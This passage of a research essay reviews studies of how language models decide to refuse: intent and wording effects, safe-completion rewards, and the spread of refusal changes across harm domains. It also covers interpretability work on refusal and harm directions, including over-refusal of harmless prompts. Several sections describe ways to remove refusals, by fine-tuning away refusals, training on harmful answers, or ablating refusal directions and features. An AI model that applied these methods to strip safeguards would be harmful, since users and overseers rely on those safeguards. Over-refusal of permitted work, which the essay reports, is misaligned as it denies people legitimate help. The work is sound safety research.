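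The topic stayed the same in the rewrites and the refusals almost disappeared, so for these requests the harm category can't have triggered them. The use the text would serve is a much better explanation. But the rewrites also changed the inferred purpose, because someone who asks how a scam works is more likely to be a student than someone who asks for a script to run one. The wording changed too, and Jordan points out that the study has no control that changes only the wording. All the prompts were also chosen to be borderline, so the results don't show that a model will discuss nerve agents freely as long as the user asks for an explanation.

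The main part of Jordan's study gives another reason for caution about intent. He asked models 60 hedged opinion questions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems, either directly or after first requesting an extreme version of the same thing. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the questions when he asked directly and 65.8% after the extreme request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 24.7% to 1.7%. The two models had the same evidence about the person's purpose but moved in opposite directions. Most of the direct refusals that Jordan examined came from Opus 5 and gave the reason that any answer would be a guess, so this isn't direct evidence about harmful requests. But it shows that when added context changes how often a model refuses, the change need not reflect a sensible inference about the person.

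### Policies for an unknown sender

A model can't see a requester's actual purpose, so its developer has to decide how it should treat everyone who might send the same message. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the model to imagine the range of people who might plausibly send a message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them.

A little arithmetic shows what such a policy implies. Let p be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, B the benefit to each honest sender and H the extra harm that each misuser could do with it. Answering is better than refusing if

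(1 − p) × B > p × H

which holds as long as p is below B / (B + H). Suppose a burglar does 20 times as much harm with lock instructions as an honest person gains from them. The limit is then 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the model should answer even if 2.6% of the people asking are burglars. If misuse would do a million times as much harm, as it might with a nerve agent, the limit is about one in a million. The model should then refuse although nearly everyone who asks is harmless, and its refusal says almost nothing about what it takes this particular person to want.

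Under this policy, intent affects refusal only through p. A single rule could therefore produce very different refusal rates for requests about locks and requests about nerve agents, without a separate disposition for each. This doesn't show that a trained model has learned anything like the rule.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI took a more trusting approach. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" among the default behaviours. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has root-level rules as well as defaults that users or developers can override. A stated purpose therefore has some legitimate influence, since a company that builds a tool for locksmiths can change some of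 the model's defaults. OpenAI has since revised the document, and Jordan cites a version dated 18 August 2026.

### Partial answers

When a developer doesn't know who is asking, it can also have the model leave out the dangerous part of the answer. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the need for this with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had been through refusal training, answered the request phrased as an engineering calculation and refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge. Yuan and colleagues call the refused request malicious, but neither request states a harmful purpose. This is only one pair of replies, but the model clearly reacted to the wording, since an answer to either request could be used in the same way.

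The method they propose, called safe completion, judges the reply instead of the requester. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning it then receives the reward

r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the reply and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A useful alternative to what the user asked for also counts as helpful. With made-up scores for a dual-use request, the reward works like this:

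| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete working instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Instructions with some details missing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General overview with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A bare refusal could have received the highest score under the older training, but here it scores lower than a reply that gives the user something safe.

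Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, then comparing them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. The comparison is well controlled, though it is a company's evaluation of its own method. The intent labels (benign, dual-use or malicious) came from a model that saw only the prompt, so they reflect cues in the prompt and may not match what the user intended.

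OpenAI's policy still gives some weight to intent. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but if a user clearly expresses an intent to do harm, the model should politely decline to give even information that would otherwise be allowed.

Users seem to prefer partial answers to other kinds of refusal. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate replies while playing a benign or malicious role, and a partial answer lowered their opinion of the model less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The nine models in the study rarely gave partial answers, perhaps because several of the reward models tested scored them poorly. However, the partial answers in the study were deliberately vague and never disclosed that anything was withheld. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics request was more honest, since it listed the details it was leaving out before offering help with a checklist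 for suppliers.

### Is refusal still one manifestation?

If a model can refuse, explain, redirect or leave out details, its refusal rate depends on which of these replies count as refusals. Zheng and colleagues count everything short of full compliance as a kind of refusal, while Jordan's judges had a separate label for partial answers.

Researchers also disagree about what a good partial answer should keep. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering a model's replies, preserves the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that steers the model towards safe content instead of a refusal. A test that only measures whether the reply is safe would give both methods the same score.

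A single disposition can produce varied replies, just as a single electric charge can exert forces of varying strength. A model might follow one rule, giving less usable detail the more dangerous that detail is and refusing outright when the danger is greatest. "Withholds dangerous help" would then describe the manifestation better than "refuses", and testers would need to measure how much usable detail each reply contains.

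A scale based on danger alone can't account for OpenAI's exception for people who say they want to do harm. The overview of car theft is equally dangerous whether or not the user announces a harmful purpose, but the model should decline only if he does. This could reflect one disposition that considers both danger and stated purpose, or two dispositions, one that withholds dangerous details and another that turns away people who say they mean harm. Researchers could try to distinguish these by training a model to be stricter about dangerous details and checking whether it also becomes stricter with people who declare a bad purpose but ask for something harmless.

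## When refusal changes for one kind of harm, does it change for the others?

Researchers can change how a model responds to one class of requests and then test it on others. These experiments are better evidence about dispositions than correlations across models, because a company's general diligence could explain the correlations but not the experimental results. If training a model to refuse fewer fraud requests also makes it refuse fewer weapons requests, something in the model must connect the two. If it still refuses weapons requests as often as before, one kind of refusal can change without the other.

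The nature of the connection is harder to establish. Suppose a model refuses a weapons request when the score w + s is high enough, and a fraud request when f + s is high enough. If training lowers the weapons score by 4 by reducing w and s equally, each falls by 2. The fraud score then also falls by 2, although the training contained no fraud requests. The shared part, s, might be a common assessment of harm, or only a habit of starting replies with an apology.

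Now suppose the training also includes fraud requests that hold the fraud score steady. The smallest adjustment that still lowers the weapons score by 4 without changing the fraud score lowers w by 2.67, lowers s by 1.33 and raises f by 1.33. A researcher could therefore find either spread or separation from the same starting model, depending on the training.

### Weakening refusal in one domain

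In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues asked whether something similar happens when a model loses its refusals in one domain without being trained on harmful answers. They trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to be less likely to repeat their own earlier refusals on one subject, either cybersecurity or physical safety. The table gives refusal scores, in per cent, before training and after training on each subject.

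| Domain | Mistral, before | After cybersecurity | After physical safety | Qwen, before | After cybersecurity | After physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
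| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 10.5 |

The cybersecurity training mostly affected refusals about cybersecurity. Mistral's refusals about physical safety also fell by 30 points, but Qwen's refusals didn't fall by much more than 10 points in any other domain. The effects of the physical safety training spread much further. In both models, it reduced refusals about cybersecurity and physical safety by about the same number of points.

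The scores for bias and toxicity measure something slightly different from refusal. In the bias test, the model reads an ambiguous story and answers a question, such as which of two people probably planted a bomb. It passes if it answers that the story doesn't give enough information, or declines to answer. Mistral's fall from 96.5% to 39.5% therefore means that it became less cautious and started to guess on the basis of religion.

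The item response formula offers a rough check on whether a change in one trait, θ, could explain the whole table. In the formula, a × (θ − b) equals the log-odds of refusal, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the refusal rate. If training only lowers θ, the log-odds can fall by different amounts in different domains, because a can differ between domains. But the ratios between these falls should be the same whichever domain the researchers target.

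In Mistral, refusal doesn't change in fixed proportions across domains. After the physical safety training, the log-odds fell by 3.3 for physical safety, 3.7 for bias and 1.3 for privacy. After the cybersecurity training, they fell by 2.2 for physical safety. If the proportions had held, the bias score would have dropped to about 70% and the privacy score to about 14%, but the actual scores were 94.5% and 28%. This calculation treats each domain as a single request of average difficulty, and each figure comes from one trained model, but the gaps are large. Training on one domain did change others, so refusal is partly shared across domains.

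### Why physical safety spread further

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. For each domain, they computed a direction from 200 prompts at an early layer, then measured its similarity to the activations on prompts from other domains. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations on physical safety prompts, while the physical safety direction was broadly similar to those on prompts from all the other domains. This matches the pattern of spread, but two target domains are far too few to show that similarity predicts spread, and the directions may reflect the prompts' topics rather than refusal.

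The choice of training prompts could also explain the difference. The cybersecurity prompts were fairly uniform, while the physical safety prompts came from several public test sets. The paper's examples include a request for bomb-making instructions, but also a question about whether to put a fork in a wall socket, which Qwen originally answered with a firm no. The judge counted harmless answers to harmful queries as refusals, so training against such answers may have weakened the models' general caution. That would explain why Qwen's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 51.5% to 10.5%. Mistral's fell only from 42% to 34.5%, however, so weaker general caution probably doesn't fully explain its results.

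The two versions of the experiment also used different training methods for Qwen. Mushtaq and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights for cybersecurity, but had to train the whole model for physical safety because Qwen otherwise kept refusing in the form of computer code. For Mistral, they trained only added weights both times, so the difference in method can't explain why the effect of physical safety training spread further in that model.

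Another possibility is that almost any further training damages refusal. *DataShield* (2026) reports harmful answers in several categories after training on data with no explicitly malicious content. A control model trained on harmless examples would help rule this out. The cybersecurity training partly serves as that control, because it was the same sort of training and barely changed the results for toxicity and privacy. General knowledge scores fell by about a point or less, so the models had not simply broken down.

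### Restoring refusal elsewhere

Mushtaq and colleagues then repeated the physical safety training, adding a small set of examples in which the model refused requests from the other domains, along with some ordinary harmless requests. Mistral's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests returned to 69.5%, slightly above where it began, while its rate for physical safety stayed low, at 40.9%. Its refusal rates recovered less in other domains, reaching 56.5% for bias and 18% for privacy. Qwen's refusal rate for cybersecurity reached 55%, compared with 93% originally.

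Refusal differed most clearly between kinds of harm under a comparison method that trained the model on harmful answers instead of against its own refusals. With the extra examples, that version of Mistral refused 99% of cybersecurity requests and scored 96% on bias, but refused only 27.7% of requests about physical safety.

This doesn't show that the domains were separate beforehand. The extra examples covered all the affected domains in equal proportions, so the training may have created the separation, as it did in the example with w, f and s. Leaving one domain out of the extra examples would be a more revealing test. If refusals about privacy recovered when the extra examples covered only bias, the two domains would have to share something that the examples restored.

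Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added small numbers of safety examples. Without safety examples, the model's replies to harmful prompts had an average harm score of 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding 150 randomly chosen examples lowered the score to 1.48, and adding 150 spread evenly across harm categories lowered it to 1.32. With 500 examples, both methods gave 0.64. Even coverage therefore seems to matter little once there are enough examples, as one would expect if refusals in different categories had much in common. But a random sample also covers many categories, so this is a weak test.

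### Transfer by subject and by task

Mushtaq and colleagues divided requests by subject, as most safety tests do. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the subject and the task separately. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising one) to get 12 kinds of request. For each of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a separate copy on bad answers to each kind, such as telling a patient who feels well that he can simply stop taking his antidepressants. They then tested every copy on all 12 kinds.

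Bad answers spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. The rate of misaligned answers was usually highest when the test used the same task as the training, although training on advice strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa. The training task also affected a model's overall rate much more than the training subject did. In OLMo 3 7B, the average rate across all 12 kinds of request ranged from 24% to 63% depending on the training task, but only from 45.5% to 47.9% depending on the training subject.

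Some of this pattern may arise because some tasks leave more room for a fluent, harmful answer than others. A request for financial advice leaves plenty, while a request to summarise a passage about mathematics leaves very little. Askin and colleagues therefore balanced this factor across tasks in a second test set, and the pattern remained.

They also found it in an artificial setting where nothing is harmful. They trained a small model on sequences of symbols, with five "subjects" that determined which symbols tended to follow one another and six "tasks" that each had two valid answers. They first taught the model to always give one of the two answers, then briefly trained it to give the other answer on one task in one subject. On that task, the share of switched answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five subjects, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training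 subject. On the other tasks, the rise ranged from almost none to 78 points, and was larger when the rule for choosing an answer was more like the trained task's rule.

Misaligned behavior can still spread more to a similar task in the same subject than to the same task in a different subject. In a related experiment, a copy of Qwen3-14B learned from another model that gave bad answers in medical tutoring. The copy then gave misaligned answers to 75% of requests for medical advice and 45% of requests for tutoring in finance.

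If refusal spreads in the same way, harm categories are a poor basis for trigger classes. Testers should also group requests by what they ask the model to do, such as giving instructions, writing a script or explaining how something works. Jordan's rewrites support this, since refusals almost disappeared when he kept the topic but asked for an explanation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the internal directions behind different kinds of refusal correspond mainly to the reason for refusing rather than the topic.

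The argument is still partly an analogy, because Askin and colleagues measured bad answers and excluded refusals from their calculations. A direct test would be to weaken refusal for one task in one subject, then measure refusals across the whole grid of tasks and subjects.

Their results also suggest that how far a change spreads depends on whether training makes the model worse or better. Retraining the misbehaving models on good answers to almost any one of the 12 kinds of request brought misaligned answers close to zero, whichever task had caused the problem. To explain similar results in another experiment, Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may be responsible. Studying only repair could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that everything belonged to one disposition, even though training on bad answers reveals clear divisions between tasks.

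### Losing refusal in code models

Another experiment shows that the subject of the training data does not always predict where refusal will fail. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter code model on three sets of 300 harmful examples. Two sets were about code and cybersecurity, and the third contained general harmful requests. All three made the model more willing to write malicious code, but the general set had the largest effect on each of three tests. After training on that set, the model complied with 92% to 98% of malicious requests.

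This fits the finding that physical safety spread further than cybersecurity, because in both cases the broader training data had the wider effect. But it involves only one model, and the three sets differ in more than their subject. The general examples may have been more varied, or their answers more plainly compliant.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether models lose the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In three models that complied with over 96% of harmful cybersecurity requests after training, probes still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly. This shows that the information was still there, and that harmful training can stop a model from acting on it. But these were new probes trained on the altered models, so the result doesn't prove that the original way of detecting harm survived.

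The altered code model often started to refuse and then supplied the harmful content anyway. It did this for 22 of the 32 requests where a refusal was at least 90% likely at the start of the reply. A test that checks only the first words of each reply would therefore miss much of the spread to other kinds of harm.

### A shared ability to produce harm

Besides weakening refusal, training on harmful answers may strengthen whatever a model uses to write them. Training on one category of harm could then affect others even if the model had a separate disposition to refuse each one. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found evidence of such a shared component. They identified weights that contributed to harmful answers in one category, set them to zero and tested the model on another category. They excluded requests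 that fit both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when going from malware to privacy.

Removing weights for one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in the others, even when the researchers had also disabled the model's ability to refuse. In their main experiments, which used many kinds of harmful requests, they removed at most about one weight in 100,000, and the model kept most of its general abilities. Much of the harmful output depended on the removed weights, but they could not produce it alone, because a model reduced to those weights stops working.

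Harm categories can therefore share mechanisms other than a disposition to refuse. So when training a model on harmful answers in one category also changes its refusals in others, as in the experiment on code models, that is weaker evidence for a single disposition. This is less of a problem for the main experiment by Mushtaq and colleagues, where the change spread even though the models were shown no harmful answers.

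Even so, shared weights can produce side effects in responses to harmless requests. After the removal, the models in the study by Orgad and colleagues refused more requests for harmless financial advice. It would be strange to conclude from this that giving financial advice and writing malware come from one disposition.

### Adding refusal inside a boundary

Some developers want to add refusals for certain requests on a subject while the model still answers others. A public information service might want a model to refuse to write targeted political propaganda but still explain how an election works. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B this distinction. They first trained it on about 40,000 refusals of manipulative political requests, with no harmless examples.

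| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative political requests refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe replies on three general harm benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 2.00% | 74.00% |

After the model learned to refuse propaganda, it stopped helping with other kinds of harm, but it also refused about three-quarters of the harmless prompts. On the log-odds scale, refusal rose by 4.9 for the harmless prompts and by 4.0 for the political requests in the training domain. The model had become reluctant in general. The fall in unsafe replies is therefore weaker evidence for a single disposition than it seems, because a model that refuses nearly everything will also refuse most harmful requests.

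Two other studies help explain such a broad effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to pretraining, in which models form very similar representations of toxic prompts and prompts that only seem toxic. What a model then learns about one kind carries over to the other. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points to the wording of the training replies. In one experiment, a stock refusal sentence appeared only in replies to harmful prompts that contained a chosen keyword, and the model was tested on harmless prompts with the same keyword. The paper concludes that both the regularity of the replies and their link to particular words affect false refusals.

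López-Ávila and colleagues had more success when they added about 5,000 harmless counterparts, which shared topics with the harmful requests. They tested the model on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless requests, with each pair on one topic. After similar training without the counterparts, the model refused 32.94% of the harmless requests and 91.88% of the harmful ones. With the counterparts, it refused 4.16% and 87.72%. The model could evidently learn to treat requests on the same topic differently. However, the same method generated both the training and test pairs, so the model may have learned features of that method as well as the intended boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

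Whether one kind of refusal appears separate from the others also depends on the strength of the intervention. *Refusal Steering* (2025) used steering to make a larger Qwen model refuse more prompts about world politics. The model's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 25% to nearly 50% with minimal effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. When the researchers tried to reach 100%, the model also refused most general prompts.

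A more informative test would be whether refusal still spreads to other harms once a model has stopped refusing harmless prompts. If a model trained to refuse requests for propaganda still refused more requests about weapons, general reluctance would no longer explain the spread, and a common assessment of harm would become more plausible. The evidence from López-Ávila and colleagues is unclear. When they added harmless prompts with alarming wording to the training, over-refusal fell sharply. They report in the text that unsafe replies on the general benchmarks also fell, but in the chart caption they write that these replies rose from near zero.

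## Is there one mechanism behind refusals?

Training a model on one kind of harm often changes its refusals of other kinds, but training experiments alone don't show why. Studying the model's activations can help, because they partly show what causes a refusal.

Refusing a harmful request involves at least three steps, since the model has to recognise the harm, decide not to answer, and word the refusal. The number of mechanisms may differ between steps. For example, one mechanism could recognise every kind of harm while several control the decision not to answer, or the other way round.

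### The single direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. They computed it from a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones.

These experiments showed that one direction can control refusal, but not what the direction represents. The two groups of requests differed in harmfulness and also in whether the model refused them, so the direction could represent either. The researchers also pooled different kinds of harm, so they couldn't tell whether each kind had its own direction.

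Pooling different kinds of harmful requests can hide differences in how a model detects them, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers. The first rises when a request is about weapons, the second when it is about fraud, and the third when the model is about to refuse. Compared with harmless requests, weapons requests raise the numbers by (2, 0, 3) and fraud requests by (0, 2, 3), so the pooled direction is the average, (1, 1, 3). Removing it from the weapons activation leaves (1, −1, 0), and removing it from the fraud activation leaves (−1, 1, 0). The refusal signal is now zero in both cases, even though this model detects weapons and fraud separately. Pooling therefore lets a researcher disable refusal without learning how the model detects either kind of request.

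Researchers usually measure the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example, the weapons and fraud directions have a cosine of 9/13, or 0.69. Separate detectors that share an output can therefore produce directions with a fairly high cosine.

In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several independent directions can each control refusal. They also described "concept cones", in which any mixture of a few basic directions in positive proportions controls refusal too. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so counting directions is a poor way to count mechanisms. One mechanism could account for a whole cone, just as one law describes how an electric charge would behave in infinitely many situations. Even two directions at right angles need not work independently,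 because later layers can combine what an earlier layer represents separately.

### Recognising harm

Chat software adds markers after the user's last word to close the user's turn and open the model's, and the model processes these before it starts its reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the end of the request with those at the end of the whole input, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To separate harm from refusal, they used two kinds of mistake, harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They then checked whether the activations for each kind were closer, on average, to those for harmful requests the model had refused or to those for harmless requests it had answered.

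| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request answered | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
| Harmless request refused | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |

At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole input, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply, though in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in the later layers. The harm and refusal directions were also quite different, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

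Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't show that the two play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test, called reply inversion, in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. They described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model normally answers "No" about a harmless request. Adding the harm direction changed this answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction didn't. With harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

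This is good evidence that the harm direction does more than trigger refusals, because here it pushed the model towards answering "Yes". It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction. If adding that direction makes a model more inclined to say "No" to anything, this could hide a change in how the model represents the request.

After finding separate directions for harm and refusal, Zhao and colleagues compared each across harm categories. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. The model's recognition of harm therefore varies more by category than its refusal does.

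Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied the part that varies. For each of 11 harm categories, they wrote 100 pairs of similar requests, such as a plan for growing cannabis indoors and a plan for growing tomatoes indoors, and computed a harm direction from the difference. They also computed a general harm direction, g, from a mixture of all the categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction, v:

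residual = v − (v · g) × g

Here g has length 1, and v · g is the amount of v that lies along g. A version of the reply-inversion test checked whether adding the residual to a harmless request makes the request seem harmful, which it should not do if general harm is all that matters. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had a large effect in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had a smaller effect. The other five, including fraud and malware, had little or none, so these five probably represent the subject of the request more than its harm.

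Adding a category's residual at one layer also usually brought the activations closer to general harm at later layers, and did so more than random directions did. This is what one would expect if the detectors for different categories feed a common assessment of harm, as in one disposition with several tracks, but not if they share only a last step. The evidence is still indirect, because the clearest results came from adding a vector more than half as large as the activation itself, and an ordinary request may not have the same effect.

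### Deciding

A model can recognise harm without refusing. When Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction to harmless requests, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them, but the other two models refused far fewer. In Qwen2.5, Park and colleagues found that the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless requests that the model classified as harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised the share classified as harmful by only 5.1 points, but made the model refuse 7.1%. Other factors also influence the decision, including the feature for commands that Klerings and colleagues studied.

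The mechanism that turns harm into refusal may form much later in training than the one that recognises harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied published checkpoints from throughout OLMo 3's training. After the first 1,000 steps, the directions that represent moral content were already close to their final pretraining form (a cosine of 0.87), and later training rotated them once without rebuilding them. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart before post-training. However, Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that models already refuse a fair amount before post-training. If post-training does build most of the refusal mechanism, it could easily connect many existing ways of recognising harm to one new output.

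Reblitz-Richardson also found that activations just before the reply vary along few dimensions, effectively 9 to 15 in the four models tested, compared with more than 33 within the text of a request. With so few dimensions, even unrelated directions tend to look similar. In three of the models, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated directions at that point would reach a cosine similarity of roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

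This is a useful reference point for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which compares a model's activations just before it replies across eleven types of refusal. About half of the types concern harmful or otherwise inappropriate requests. The rest include requests that lack essential information ("incomplete") and requests for something the model can't do, such as transcribing a recording ("unsupported"). The researchers computed a direction for each type from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones. The paper describes cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions as typical, but in Gemma 2 9B they ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and only 18 of the 55 pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Some of the Gemma figures are below.

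| | Hate speech | Crime | Unsupported | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Crime | 0.92 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unsupported | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Incomplete | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1 |

The eleven directions differ by more than noise, because directions computed from different prompts of the same type had cosines above 0.95. But most of the difference comes from refusals that have nothing to do with harm. The directions for hate speech, crime and other inappropriate topics had cosines of 0.81 to 0.92 with one another. This might be partly because all three came from the same data set, but the direction for unsafe prompts from another source was just as close to them (0.82 to 0.89). Harmful and non-harmful types had cosines of only 0.4 to 0.5, which is little evidence that they share anything if Gemma's activations at this point lie in as narrow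 a range of directions as those of the models that Reblitz-Richardson measured.

The study's best-known result is that amplifying any of the eleven directions has almost the same effect. At the strength used for the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers amplified. At a moderate strength, its refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 38% for three of the non-safety types to 82% for unqualified professional advice. The stronger steering therefore hid real differences between the directions, and the researchers acknowledge in the appendix that the near-identical behaviour is the limit at high strength.

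Removing a direction separates the types of refusal better. After the researchers removed a single direction derived from safety prompts, the three models refused at most 11% of requests about hate speech, crime and other inappropriate topics. They still refused about 30% to 50% of most non-safety types, so those refusals must depend on something else. However, Llama and Qwen refused only 11% and 15% of incomplete requests, and Llama still refused 43% of one set of unsafe prompts. The test prompts were ones that Gemma had refused, so the figures for Llama and Qwen aren't true before-and-after comparisons.

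These results also depend heavily on how researchers estimate the direction. In Gemma, removing one direction computed from a certain data set ended 1.8% of refusals, while removing another from the same data set ended 75.8%. So a failed removal is weak evidence that two types of refusal have separate mechanisms, because the researchers may have missed the direction that mattered. Removing a direction computed from a plain mixture of all eleven types ended only 27% to 46% of refusals on average. The main text reports 69.5% to 87.1% for these mixtures, which would suggest a large shared component, but those figures match the appendix's best results for directions built in other ways.

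The researchers also looked for a shared core with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked its 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on ordinary ones, and took the top 1,000 for each type. Nearly 900 appeared on all eleven lists, but many of the 1,000 may have little to do with refusal, because an autoencoder of this kind typically has only about 90 features active at once.

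### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Comparisons between types of refusal are hard to interpret when the prompts also differ in subject and wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using matched sets of four requests. For example, all four might ask how to find a phone number. In one, the person doesn't exist, so the model should say it doesn't know. In another, the person is real but the number is private, so the model should refuse on safety grounds. The other two are similar requests that the model can answer. The analysis used 213 such sets, and six models had handled every one as intended, so it covers only clear cases.

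For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the answerable requests from the refused ones. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. They also report that the part of each direction lying along a common direction has a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a possible 1. This length follows from the cosine, so it adds no evidence of a shared mechanism. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of c, the part of each along the line halfway between them has length √((1 + c) / 2), which is 0.92 when c is 0.70. Even for two directions at right angles, it would be 0.71.

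Tests with probes show that safety refusals and knowledge refusals overlap but are not interchangeable. A probe trained to identify safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, about as well as it identified safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Knowledge refusals may instead have an easy cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that the second probe learned to detect.

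### Two circuits or a shared last step?

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested whether two kinds of refusal run on separate circuits. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer questions about the model, such as what its system prompt is. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off features associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off features associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

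The separation is less clean than it first appears, because the second result is mostly a change in wording. After the intervention, the model more often deflected questions about itself instead of formally refusing them, but it disclosed little more than before. Each of these tests also used only 10 to 20 prompts.

Khindkar and Povarova considered whether the model has two complete refusal circuits or two detectors that feed a shared refusal mechanism. They favour two circuits because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths in the network. But the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because two detectors could also work at different depths. Switching off the features for harmful requests near the end of the network also made the model more compliant with questions about itself, as one would expect if the two routes join.

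Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of harm may spread to others because it acts on refusal signals that all kinds share. But when Mushtaq and colleagues trained models not to refuse cybersecurity requests, refusals in most other domains barely changed. Shared signals therefore can't be the whole explanation, and some of the training's effect must have come before the routes from different kinds of harm to refusal join. Refusals of harmful requests most plausibly depend on a largely shared decision stage, with inputs that training can strengthen or weaken separately.

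Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to accept harmful requests and found that its harm signal hardly changed. This fits the idea that such training breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing. But they report a similar result for the refusal signal, even though the model had stopped refusing, so something must have changed that neither measurement picked up.

### Wording the refusal

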